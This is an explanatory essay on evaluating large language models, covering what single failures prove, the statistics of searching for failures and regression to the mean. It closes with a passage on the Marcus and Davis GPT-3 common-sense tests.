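# What a Language Model's Failure Shows: Testing for "Can't", "Can't Reliably" and "Can't Perfectly"

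## Can't, can't reliably, can't perfectly: three claims about a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Researchers measure these models by setting tasks with known answers and counting how many the model gets right. Outside research, much of what people believe about the models' limits rests on single cases. Someone posts a silly answer from a model, and readers conclude that language models can't do that sort of task.

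In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) warned against concluding from a failure that a model can't do a task, because a model often fails and then succeeds once the user rewords the request. Bowman was also wary of single successes, which may come from a memorised example or from somebody picking the best of many outputs.

A second difficulty is that "can't" covers three different claims. Suppose three models multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, and they get 0%, 60% and 99.5% of the products right. The first can't multiply three-digit numbers, the second can't do it reliably, and the third can't do it perfectly. A single wrong product looks the same from all three. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs to know how the model produced that answer and how the person showing it found it.

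### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long number may take several. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole answer as a product of these steps:

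$$P(t_1,\dots,t_L \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} q(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the probability the model gives to token $t_i$ after everything before it. The formula doesn't check the arithmetic. As Baptista and colleagues point out, nothing prevents a model from writing that 2 × 2 = 5, though the probability may be very low.

Choosing the next token usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Baptista and colleagues asked a model from the Qwen family to calculate 378 × 64, which is 24,192. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote out the long multiplication in one run and reached 24,192. In another it skipped the working and gave 24,048. Four of the five runs were correct. At temperature zero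 the same model had answered 24,072, so a tester who switched off the randomness would have recorded a failure on a product the model got right in most runs at 0.5. Five runs on one product is a tiny experiment, but it shows that the same prompt can get both right and wrong answers.

Even at temperature zero, a model can in practice give different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding,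 a different order can produce a very slightly different sum, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. With arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A model's performance depends on more than chance. Companies often put their own instructions before the user's question. The model may have tools, such as a calculator or the ability to run code, and it may write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for whatever a tester does to draw out a model's best performance, including choosing the prompt, instructions and tools, how much the model reasons, and any further training.

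Reasoning for longer can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave leading models of the time 500 multiplications, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and instructions not to use a calculator. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 14.2% right at its minimal reasoning setting, using about 21 tokens per problem, and 97.8% at its high setting, using about 8,700. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 20.6% to 42.2% with a similar increase in tokens. Kreitner and colleagues could not check whether the companies' systems used tools despite the instructions, so they treat these scores as upper bounds. Tools do affect accuracy. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of addition, accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

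More reasoning is not always better. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested models on 1,500 astronomical classification problems with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.7 percentage points and GPT-5.4 gained 7.4, while the smallest Qwen model did worse. Users also can't always tell how much reasoning they are getting. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that telling models to reason step by step raised the accuracy of models from 2023 but made much less difference to newer ones. This fits the idea that developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models through training and hidden prompts.

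### Item, wording, attempt and range of cases

An item is one test question with its correct answer, such as 378 × 64 = 24,192. A tester can word the same item in many ways. An attempt is a model's answer to one prompt, and a second attempt at the same prompt can differ. The range of cases is everything a claim is meant to cover. For three-digit multiplication, that is 810,000 ordered pairs of numbers.

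Changing the wording of a prompt can make a model's answer to a question better or worse. When Baptista and colleagues added a page of instructions and a worked example before the question, their model's answer to 473 × 45 went from an incorrect 21,385 to the correct 21,285, but its answer to 874 × 25 went from correct to 6,128. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, asking each one 100 times in each wording. On one question, accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with "Please answer" than with "I order you to answer", and on another it was 63 points lower. These were the largest differences among the 198 questions, so chance probably exaggerates them a little. Averaged over all the questions, the difference was negligible.

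Items and attempts are easy to confuse because both produce wrong answers. Take the 60% model again. Perhaps every product comes out right on 60% of attempts. Or perhaps 60% of the products come out right every time and the other 40% never do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with a standard identity:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_{x}\big[\mathrm{E}_{\epsilon}[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\epsilon}[A]\big]$$

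$A$ is the score (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $x$ is the item and $\epsilon$ is the chance element in an attempt. The left side is the total variation in scores. On the right, the first term is the variation between items and the second is the variation between attempts at the same item. For the 60% model, the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 whether its failures are random or fixed. If the model has a 60% chance of getting each product right, all the variation is between attempts, and asking again will often help. If it always fails on the same products, all the variation is between items, and asking again won't help. Real models differ in this respect. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) covers 26 small and medium models on repeated runs of the same tests. Each model's overall score hardly changed over ten runs, but models with almost equal scores differed greatly in how consistently they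 answered a given question.

The range of cases matters as much. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models on multiplication with no tools and room for only a bare answer. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit products right, 18% of two-digit by three-digit ones and 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit ones, so "Can it multiply?" has no single answer for this model. According to earlier work reviewed in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one even with the randomness switched off. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, conclude that a single item is too noisy to show what a model is capable of, and the name of a whole benchmark is too coarse. They define capability over groups of items that share the same kind of input,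 task, required operations and form of answer.

### Typical cases and searched-for failures

A typical case is an item drawn at random from the requests or tasks that a claim is about. Bolton and colleagues drew 3,000 of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers at random, so their percentages estimate how well the models multiply such pairs in general, at least with that prompt.

Other people use adversarial selection, choosing items because some model got them wrong. This can be a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting score doesn't measure a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the 99.5% model always fails on the same 4,050 pairs. It will score 0% on a test built from 500 of them, just as the 0% model would. If its errors instead vary at random between attempts, it will get about 99.5% of the 500 chosen pairs right on a second run, and the apparent weakness will disappear.

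A single example of failure may come from a first attempt or from a search. A first attempt is the model's answer the first time anyone tries an item, with no earlier results discarded. A searched-for failure is found by trying many items, wordings or attempts and keeping one that went wrong. Someone who feeds random pairs to the 60% model will see a wrong product within two or three tries on average. With the 99.5% model it takes about 200 tries, which is an afternoon's work by hand or a few minutes' with a script. Screenshots of the two failures look alike, and neither shows how many right answers came before it.

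### The three claims, exactly

Philosophers have long argued over what it is to have an ability, but testing needs only working definitions.

- *Can't*: no reasonable way of asking, within a stated budget, gets the model to succeed more often than guessing would.
- *Can't reliably*: the model succeeds sometimes, but fails more often than a stated threshold on a stated range of cases.
- *Can't perfectly*: the model's failure rate on a stated range of cases is above zero, however small.

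"Can't" is the strongest of the three claims and the hardest to establish, because it covers prompts that nobody has tried yet. A score of 0% on one prompt doesn't establish it, and neither does a very low score. Gemma got 2.6% of 3,000 larger products right, which is 78 answers. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this is almost guessing, but someone who could estimate each product to within one percent and also knew its last digit would get perhaps five of the 3,000 exactly right. However, about 2% of three-digit pairs include a round hundred, such as 300, and these could account for most of the model's successes. If so, "can't" might still be true of the remaining pairs, and anyone making that claim should specify that they mean only those pairs. They would also have to let the model write out its working first, which this test did not.

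"Can't reliably" depends on the threshold. The 60% model falls short of any standard an accountant would accept. The 99.5% model is reliable enough if one error in a hundred is acceptable, but not if the limit is one in a thousand. "Can't perfectly" is true of all three models, and presumably of everyone who does long multiplication by hand, so it gives most people little useful information.

A theorist who argues that systems of this kind are incapable of arithmetic needs the "can't" claim to be true, and the 60% model refutes it about as well as the 99.5% model does. Showing that one model can't do arithmetic wouldn't prove the theory, since, as Bowman notes, another model may still manage the task.

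A firm buying a model to check invoices, by contrast, cares about the failure rate on its own invoices, at a price it is willing to pay. Its decision depends on whether "can't reliably" is true of the model for that task, and "can't perfectly" is nearly irrelevant. Participants in the discussions behind *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineering, counted cost among the things to evaluate alongside correctness, since a slightly better output may not be worth a much larger bill.

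The operator of a critical system, such as one that calculates drug doses, needs to know the model's failure rate even if it is small, not just that the model "can multiply". At 10,000 calculations a day, the model with 99.5% accuracy makes about 50 mistakes.

Meincke and colleagues tie pass marks to uses in much the same way. They count a question as passed if the model gets it right on all 100 attempts (where no error is tolerable), on 90 (where human-level error is acceptable) or on 51 (where the user asks several times and takes the majority answer). Computer scientists use related measures called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k, the chance that all of them are. With the standard prompt, the share of questions that GPT-4o passed was 22 points above the 25% expected from guessing when the pass mark was 51, 11 points above when it was 90 and 5 points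 above when it was 100. The 5-point difference was within the margin of error. But 25% is too high a baseline for the strictest mark, because someone guessing among four options would get 25% of single attempts right but would essentially never get the same question right 100 times in a row. The drop from 22 points to 5 remains, and it comes entirely from the choice of pass mark.

### Version, date, budget and range

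Anyone who makes one of these claims has to name the model version, the date, the budget and the range of cases. Versions with similar names can perform very differently. Li and colleagues at Baidu gave a model further training and saw its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fall by nearly half, to 25.1. The new version often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a fault in the training had prevented it from learning where to stop. After they fixed the fault, the score rose to 66.4. The date matters because a company can change the system behind a product's name, including its hidden instructions, without the user noticing. The budget covers the attempts, tokens, tools and money that the tester allowed.

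With all four in place, the result is that in 2025 GPT-5 failed on 85.8% of multiplications of numbers with up to 15 significant digits, at its minimal reasoning setting, with about 21 tokens per problem and instructions not to use tools. That supports "can't reliably" at any threshold a buyer would set. The shorter claim "GPT-5 can't multiply" is false, as its score at the high reasoning setting shows.

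## What one failure proves in logic and in probability

The Qwen model answered 24,072 to 378 × 64 at temperature zero. This one wrong answer refutes any claim that the model always gets such products right, because a single counterexample disproves a claim about every case. It also proves "can't perfectly" for any range of cases that includes this product, provided the answer key is correct and the tester used the version and settings specified in the claim.

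The failure doesn't show that the model can't succeed. A model can do something if some way of asking works, and one way may fail where another succeeds. The same Qwen model reached 24,192 in most of its runs at a higher temperature. The failure also doesn't settle whether the model can succeed reliably, because a single answer is very little evidence about a success rate.

One right answer refutes the claim that a model never succeeds at a task, but not the claim that it can't do the task, because it may have guessed.

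### What it takes to say that a model can do something

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on the philosophy of human abilities to explain what claims about ability mean for language models. They start with a deliberately naive test in which we ask the model one question under one set of conditions, then conclude that it has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. People reason in roughly this way when they judge a model from a screenshot of one answer. To show what is wrong with the test, they imagine a man named Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

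Kevin could be right about one vase by luck, so crediting him with an ability requires reliability, meaning success across a range of questions. Harding and Sharadin give the extreme case of a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any answer, including a correct one, but nobody would say it can multiply. How reliable a model must be depends on the ability. For a harmful ability, such as writing hate speech, even one instance may be a concern.

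Kevin could also be wrong about a vase because the room is dark. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (what someone does with it on a particular occasion). The dark room affects Kevin's performance but not his competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand how the tester worded the question. Understanding the wording is a side demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Models face side demands too. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may fail to answer a false-belief test in the required format, yet give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. The survey adds that human participants often get instructions and practice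 trials that models don't.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper, concludes that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability. It notes that performance can fall short of competence because of side demands, computational limits, or interference between mechanisms inside the model.

This distinction can excuse too much, because if every failure can count as mere performance, no number of failures would show that a model lacks an ability. An excuse should therefore come with a testable prediction. For example, if Kevin failed because of the dark, he will do better with the lights on. Likewise, a model that failed because of the answer format will do better in another format.

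Harding and Sharadin's last condition, non-coincidence, is that the model mustn't reach the right answer by accident. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it hasn't added the numbers. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the same sum, and the model again happens to produce 57. Kevin could have a similar success if he had memorised the label of every vase in the test, or if he was sorting the vases by condition and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones.

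Their own account combines these conditions. A model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of questions whenever it "tries" to do X. "Trying" here means that doing X explains the model's output better than doing something else would, and it implies nothing about a mind. One way to check this is to change the question. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first check, since its answer stays at 57 when the sum becomes 58. The model that produces random numbers will probably fail the second, because its answer will change even though the sum hasn't.

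These checks also apply to wrong answers. If the user had told the model to answer 58 to every question, its answer to 23 + 34 would have been wrong, but that error would not be evidence that the model can't add.

To apply the account, a tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions. The tester then uses a test chosen in advance to discard the answers on which the model wasn't trying, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If the model doesn't succeed reliably under any set of conditions, the tester concludes that it is "not able". This conclusion still goes beyond the evidence, because it covers all possible conditions and the tester has tried only some of them.

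Discarding answers also makes the account a poor guide for some users. If a model refused to process 40 of a firm's 100 invoices and handled the other 60 perfectly, Harding and Sharadin's procedure would credit it with the ability. The firm would say that the model can't do the job reliably, and for the firm's purposes that would be right. Harding and Sharadin leave room for this by treating ability in a particular deployment separately from general ability. For example, Kevin could use his memorised labels to work for an auctioneer who sells only those vases.

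### Whether a success or a failure tells more

In *GPT 3*, a 2020 page of experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A model may fail because of a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, so the question is whether any prompt works. Gwern compares this to IQ testing. People can easily fail an IQ test on purpose but are unlikely to do brilliantly by accident, so a psychologist learns little from a sullen child's low score. Critics who report a failure should therefore say whether they tried several approaches, whether the settings suited the task and where in the answer the model went wrong.

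Gwern did not apply the slogan absolutely in practice. One experiment used a parity task, in which the answer is 0 or 1 depending on whether a count is even or odd. Gwern looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two digits instead of sampling answers. They stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained, and Gwern took this as a sign that the model was learning nothing from the examples. This is fairly good evidence that the ability was absent, but only for that way of asking.

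Warstadt and Bowman (2022) wrote in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* that "positive results from model learners are more meaningful than negative results." The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) took the opposite view in reply, arguing in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that failures are more informative.

Warstadt and Bowman asked what children need in order to learn a language. Suppose a model learns a grammar rule without ever seeing a certain kind of sentence. If the model has no advantage over a child, its success suggests that children don't need such sentences either. If the model fails, the cause could be the missing sentences or something else that children have and the model lacks, such as sight or conversation. A failure would be as informative as a success if the model had every advantage that a child has. In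 practice, taking advantages away from a model is much easier than giving it all of a child's.

Kodner and colleagues reply that a success proves nothing unless the test distinguishes real knowledge from a shortcut. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test that Warstadt and Bowman helped to create, consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some pairs test subject-verb agreement. The subject is right next to the verb in two-thirds of these, and it is the first noun in the sentence in all of them. A model that matched every verb to the first noun would get a perfect score on these pairs without any knowledge of sentence structure.

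There is evidence that simple methods can do well on parts of such tests. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) built two very crude models that use sequences of only five words or five parts of speech. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on the same speech to and by children. At least one of the crude models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sentence types in Zorro, a simplified relative of BLiMP, and on about a third of the 67 in BLiMP. BabyBERTa was still better on average, scoring 79% on Zorro against 63% and 58% for the crude models. So the tests measure something beyond five-word patterns, but for many of the sentence types, a pass shows little.

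Kodner and colleagues give another example from multiple-choice questions about images, each with four options. Random guessing would score 25%. Models scored 52.9% when they saw only the answer options and 65.7% when they also saw the image and the question.

Gwern and the linguists are mostly talking about different claims. Gwern is right that one good success can undermine a claim of "can't" and that one failure can't establish it. Kodner and colleagues ask whether a model works as a human mind does. A failure that no human learner would produce counts against that for the particular model and training tested, though they note that a related model might do better. They are also right that a success is good evidence only if shortcuts can't pass the test. But side demands make failures ambiguous much as shortcuts make successes ambiguous, so their ranking doesn't hold in general either.

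Whether a right or a wrong answer is stronger evidence depends largely on how easy the test is to pass without the ability. Compare a good model, which gets 90% of items right, with one that only guesses. On a two-option item, a right answer is 1.8 times as probable from the good model (90% against 50%), while a wrong answer is five times as probable from the guesser (50% against 10%), so the linguists' ranking is correct here. Suppose instead that the item is a long multiplication, where a guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Gwern's slogan works for this sort of task, because a right answer is 9,000 times as probable from the good model, while a wrong one is only about ten times as probable from the guesser.

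### How likely a search is to find a failure

These comparisons assume a single attempt at a randomly chosen item. Many published failures were found by searching for them, which changes the probabilities a great deal.

Suppose a model fails on each try with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The probability that all $N$ tries succeed is $(1-p)^N$. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

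$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one failure is 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300. As a rough rule, a searcher needs $3/p$ tries for a 95% chance, where $p$ is the failure rate. For the model that succeeds 99.5% of the time, half of all searches end within 139 tries, well short of the average of 200.

The tries can be spread across many people. If 10,000 people each ask one question of a model that fails once in a thousand, about ten of them will see a failure, and the chance that nobody does is around one in 22,000. Each of the ten can truthfully say that it happened on the first try. But a reader who sees only their posts is seeing the result of a search, because the other 9,990 or so people had no failure to report.

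The same formula applies to successes. Gwern estimated that about one in five of GPT-3's poems was worth showing, or perhaps one in three, compared with one in 50 to 100 for its predecessor. At one in five, somebody who generates five poems has a 67% chance of getting at least one good one. Readers can use Gwern's ratio to judge roughly how many poems were generated for each one shown, and a similar ratio would help them interpret a published failure.

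### How much a found failure should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{first hypothesis})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{second hypothesis})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks a model fails either 90% or 2% of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. A failure on one random first attempt is 0.90/0.02 = 45 times as likely under the high rate as under the low one. After seeing such a failure, the reader should be about 98% sure that the model fails 90% of the time.

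If the evidence is that somebody found a failure within 200 tries, the fraction is

$$\frac{1-0.10^{200}}{1-0.98^{200}} \approx \frac{1}{0.982} \approx 1.02$$

The same reader should move from 50% to just over 50%. Either model would almost certainly have failed at least once in 200 tries, so finding a failure barely helps to tell them apart.

| Tries allowed | Chance of a failure if the rate is 90% | Chance of a failure if the rate is 2% | Odds in favour of the 90% rate |
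|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 45 to 1 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 18% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 to 1 |

Readers usually don't know how many tries there were. If a reader thinks a screenshot is equally likely to show a first attempt or the result of a 200-try search, it favours the high rate by only about 1.9 to 1. The possibility of a long search removes most of the screenshot's value as evidence.

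A search for failures is very informative if it is reported in full. Four failures in 200 tries would be overwhelming evidence for the 2% rate over the 90% rate. Even the position of the first failure helps. If the first two tries succeeded and the third failed, the evidence favours the 2% rate by about 2 to 1, because a model that fails 90% of the time would rarely succeed twice in a row.

### What zero failures or zero successes leave open

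Small samples mislead in the other direction too. A tester who sees no failures in 100 tries may be tempted to call the model perfect. The usual check is to ask how high the failure rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean run. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, which comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 100 tries without a failure, the bound is just under 3%. If the operator of the drug-dose system relied on that test and ran 10,000 calculations a day, the system could make almost 300 mistakes a day and still be consistent with the test result. A tester needs about 3,000 tries without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a thousand.

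The same calculation works for successes. No successes in ten tries still allows a success rate of up to about 26%. One failure in one try, even a genuine first attempt on a random item, rules out only success rates above 95% at the usual standard.

Statisticians shorten the formula to the "rule of three", which puts the bound at about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation is poor for small samples (at ten tries it gives 30% instead of 26%), and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug trials, recommends it only for samples above 30. Similarly, a trial in which no patient suffered a side effect doesn't show that the drug never causes it. The guide recommends asking how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

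The rule also appears in definitions of what a model can't do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as incapable of a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the bound after no successes in 128 samples, and treats the problem as feasible if the rate is at least 12.5%. By the paper's own arithmetic, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, independently, will solve the whole problem on 0.24% of attempts. It then has a 73% chance of scoring zero out of 128. Yet 0.24% may be far better than guessing on a problem with a long answer. The 2.3% threshold is a reasonable way to define a problem as out of practical reach with 128 samples, but it doesn't establish "can't" in the sense of doing no better than chance.

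### What breaks the independence assumption

These numbers are reliable only if every try has the same chance of failure and the tries are independent. In testing, often neither is true.

Repeating one prompt at temperature zero is the clearest example of trials that aren't independent. A comment in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, points out that if the most probable answer to a prompt is wrong, GPT-3 will give that answer every time at this setting, even if sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the results would almost always give the right one. A hundred such failures are therefore little more evidence than one. The small differences between runs that Thinking Machines found don't make the calculation valid, because the runs are still nearly identical. Asking again in the same conversation also breaks independence, because the model's next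 answer depends on text that includes its previous one.

Differences between items matter as well. Imagine two models, each with an overall failure rate of 1%. One fails on 1% of attempts at every item. The other always fails on 1% of the items and never on the rest. With a fresh random item on each try, both will show a failure within 100 tries with probability 63%. With one random item tried 100 times, the first model still has a 63% chance of failing at least once, but the second has a 1% chance, however long the tester continues. This is why Wang and colleagues apply the formula to each item separately and then average. If $p_i$ is the success rate on item $i$ and there are $M$ items, the expected share of items with at least one success in $k$ attempts is

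$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Putting the average success rate into the simple formula gives too high a figure whenever the items differ in difficulty and $k$ is more than one.

Items can also resemble one another. BLiMP has 1,000 pairs for each of its 67 sentence types, and the pairs within a type all come from a template. Passing all 1,000 pairs of one type shows that a model handles the template. But those pairs may be equivalent to only a few independent tests, so the rule of three doesn't justify concluding that the model fails on fewer than 0.3% of English sentences with that grammatical feature.

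People who search for failures notice which kinds of question cause trouble and try more of them, so they usually find a failure sooner than they would by drawing items at random. A quick find by a skilled searcher is therefore weaker evidence of a high overall failure rate than an equally quick find by a script that draws random items.

### Why failed items do better the second time

Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 items right on half of its attempts. A critic runs the set once, finds about 500 wrong answers and publishes those items as a list of things the model can't do. Someone else runs the same model on the list, and it gets about 250 right. The score has risen from 0% to 50%, although the model hasn't changed, because the critic selected items that the model had failed by chance.

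This is regression to the mean. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains it with blood pressure: patients with extreme readings one day tend to have readings closer to average the next, because part of the first reading was random error. *Regressive research* examines research on unconscious mental processes, where researchers often test whether participants were aware of something and then analyse only those who seem unaware. In the extreme case it considers, which closely resembles the 1,000 items, the awareness test is no better than a coin toss, so the "unaware" group is a random half of the participants. That group would perform as well as everyone else, and the researchers would wrongly credit its performance to unconscious processing.

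How far a score recovers depends on why the model failed. If $p$ is the model's success rate on an item, the expected score when it retries the items it failed once is

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{E}[1-p]}$$

The average is over all items in the original set. The numerator is the variation between attempts at the same item, and the denominator is the overall failure rate. For the 60% model with purely random errors, this gives 0.24/0.40, so it will get 60% of its failed items right on a second run. If the model always fails on the same 40% of products, the numerator is zero, so the second score is also zero.

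Most sets of items will include some that the model always solves, some that it sometimes solves and some that it never solves. Suppose a model always solves 400 of 1,000 items, solves another 400 half the time and never solves the remaining 200. After one run, it will have failed the 200 it never solves and about 200 of those it solves half the time, so it will score about 25% on a retest of the failures. If the critic keeps only items that the model failed three times in a row, about 50 of the items it can sometimes solve remain alongside the 200 it never solves, and the retest score drops to about 10%. Requiring repeated failures removes many of the items that the model failed by chance, but not all of them.

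The same effect can make a company seem to have fixed an embarrassing failure after it spread online, or make a new version seem better than the old one on a list of the old one's failures. It may also explain some of the recoveries when people retested questions that GPT-3 had failed, though those retests differed from the originals in other ways too. Medical researchers guard against the problem with a placebo group, whose members also tend to improve after enrolling when their symptoms are worst. A tester can do something similar by running the old version again on the same list, or by retesting the items that the model got right. In the example of the 1,000 even-chance items, the score on the items it got right would fall from 100% to about 50%, the score on the failed items would rise from zero to about 50%, and the total would stay at around 500.

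## Failures collected by critics: the dispute over GPT-3's common sense

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI began giving selected users access to GPT-3. The model continued whatever text a user typed, rather than replying as a chatbot would, so people tested its common sense by writing the start of a story and reading what came next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis couldn't get access from OpenAI, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

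*GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review that August, illustrated their conclusions with six failures. In one story, someone with a bad cold, who can't smell anything, pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer go to court in a bathing suit. The other three involved clothes left at a dry cleaner's, a present for someone named Jack, and a glass of lemonade that the narrator stirs with a cigarette.

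Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 is "not a reliable interpreter of the world", which is a claim of "can't reliably". They also made the much stronger claim that it learns correlations between words "and nothing more" and never infers anything about the world, which is a claim of "can't". Six failures are far too few to support the stronger claim. Whether they support the weaker one depends on how Marcus and Davis found them.

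### How Marcus and Davis chose their tests

The article linked to *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, in which Marcus and Davis (2020) listed every prompt they had run on GPT-3, with the model's continuation and their grade. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 "flawed" answers in 157 tests.

They also explained why they considered those totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to use the collection as a benchmark. They had designed the prompts to be hard for the language technology of the time, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled well and kept no record of the ones they dropped. The list also included near-duplicates, because they had rerun some prompts after finding typing errors.

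This was an honest account of a search for failures, but it didn't say how many prompts Marcus and Davis had discarded, which was the number readers most needed. One blogger objected that there could have been 100 unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. If so, and if GPT-3 would also have passed the discarded prompts, its failure rate on everything Marcus and Davis thought of would have been about 1%. If they had discarded only a handful, it would have been close to 45%, and the record is compatible with either rate.

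GPT-3 did well on many of the prompts, even though they had been kept because the game failed them. If the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, all 157 tests would have been failures. Regression to the mean explains some of the successes, since the game must have failed some prompts by chance. The game was also a poor stand-in for GPT-3. Its developer, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned early that August that the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, a measure to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's system. If Marcus and Davis judged prompts by that first reply, they mostly removed prompts that GPT-2 could handle, and the selection against GPT-3 was weaker than it looks. There is no way to check this without the discarded prompts.

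### The same prompts at two settings

Summers-Stay ran almost every prompt twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7, the setting he preferred. The published totals combine the two settings, but a reader can separate them by going through the grades. GPT-3 continued 75 prompts at both settings, succeeding on 45 at temperature zero and 23 at 0.7. It succeeded at both settings on only 18 prompts, at one setting on 32 and at neither on 25. So it could produce an acceptable continuation for at least 50 of the 75.

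GPT-3 succeeded once on each of two prompts for which the article printed only a failure, out of six failures in all. At temperature 0.7, GPT-3 got the dining table through the doorway by taking it apart. At temperature zero, it wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the lemonade glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a sensible consequence.

Randomness is one likely reason for the gap between the settings. Another is that Marcus and Davis graded the whole continuation, so a longer or less predictable one had more chances to go wrong. In one story, four children scare off a bear but still have a problem. GPT-3 correctly named the leaking tent, then added that the children in the story "are like people", and the answer counted as a failure. In another, a cat gives up waiting for a mouse and eats cat food instead. That is reasonable, but the next sentence is about a pig, so the answer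 also failed. Staying on topic after giving the answer is a side demand when testing whether a model knows that a leaking tent needs fixing.

Some prompts were also strange enough that a strange continuation was reasonable. In one, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued the story by having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but a diner who has just tried to drink soup with eyeglasses might.

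Other failures are harder to excuse. GPT-3 was asked how many trophies were on a shelf that started with 15, after five were sold and one was added, and it answered 15. It also failed in all eight attempts to describe what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. The attempts covered two kinds of eclipse and both sides of the Moon, with each combination tried at two settings.

### Rewording the prompts

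Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reword the questions, and gave an example themselves. They told GPT-3 that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, repeated the juice story and offered two answers. GPT-3 correctly chose "This is a safe mixture." They argued that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

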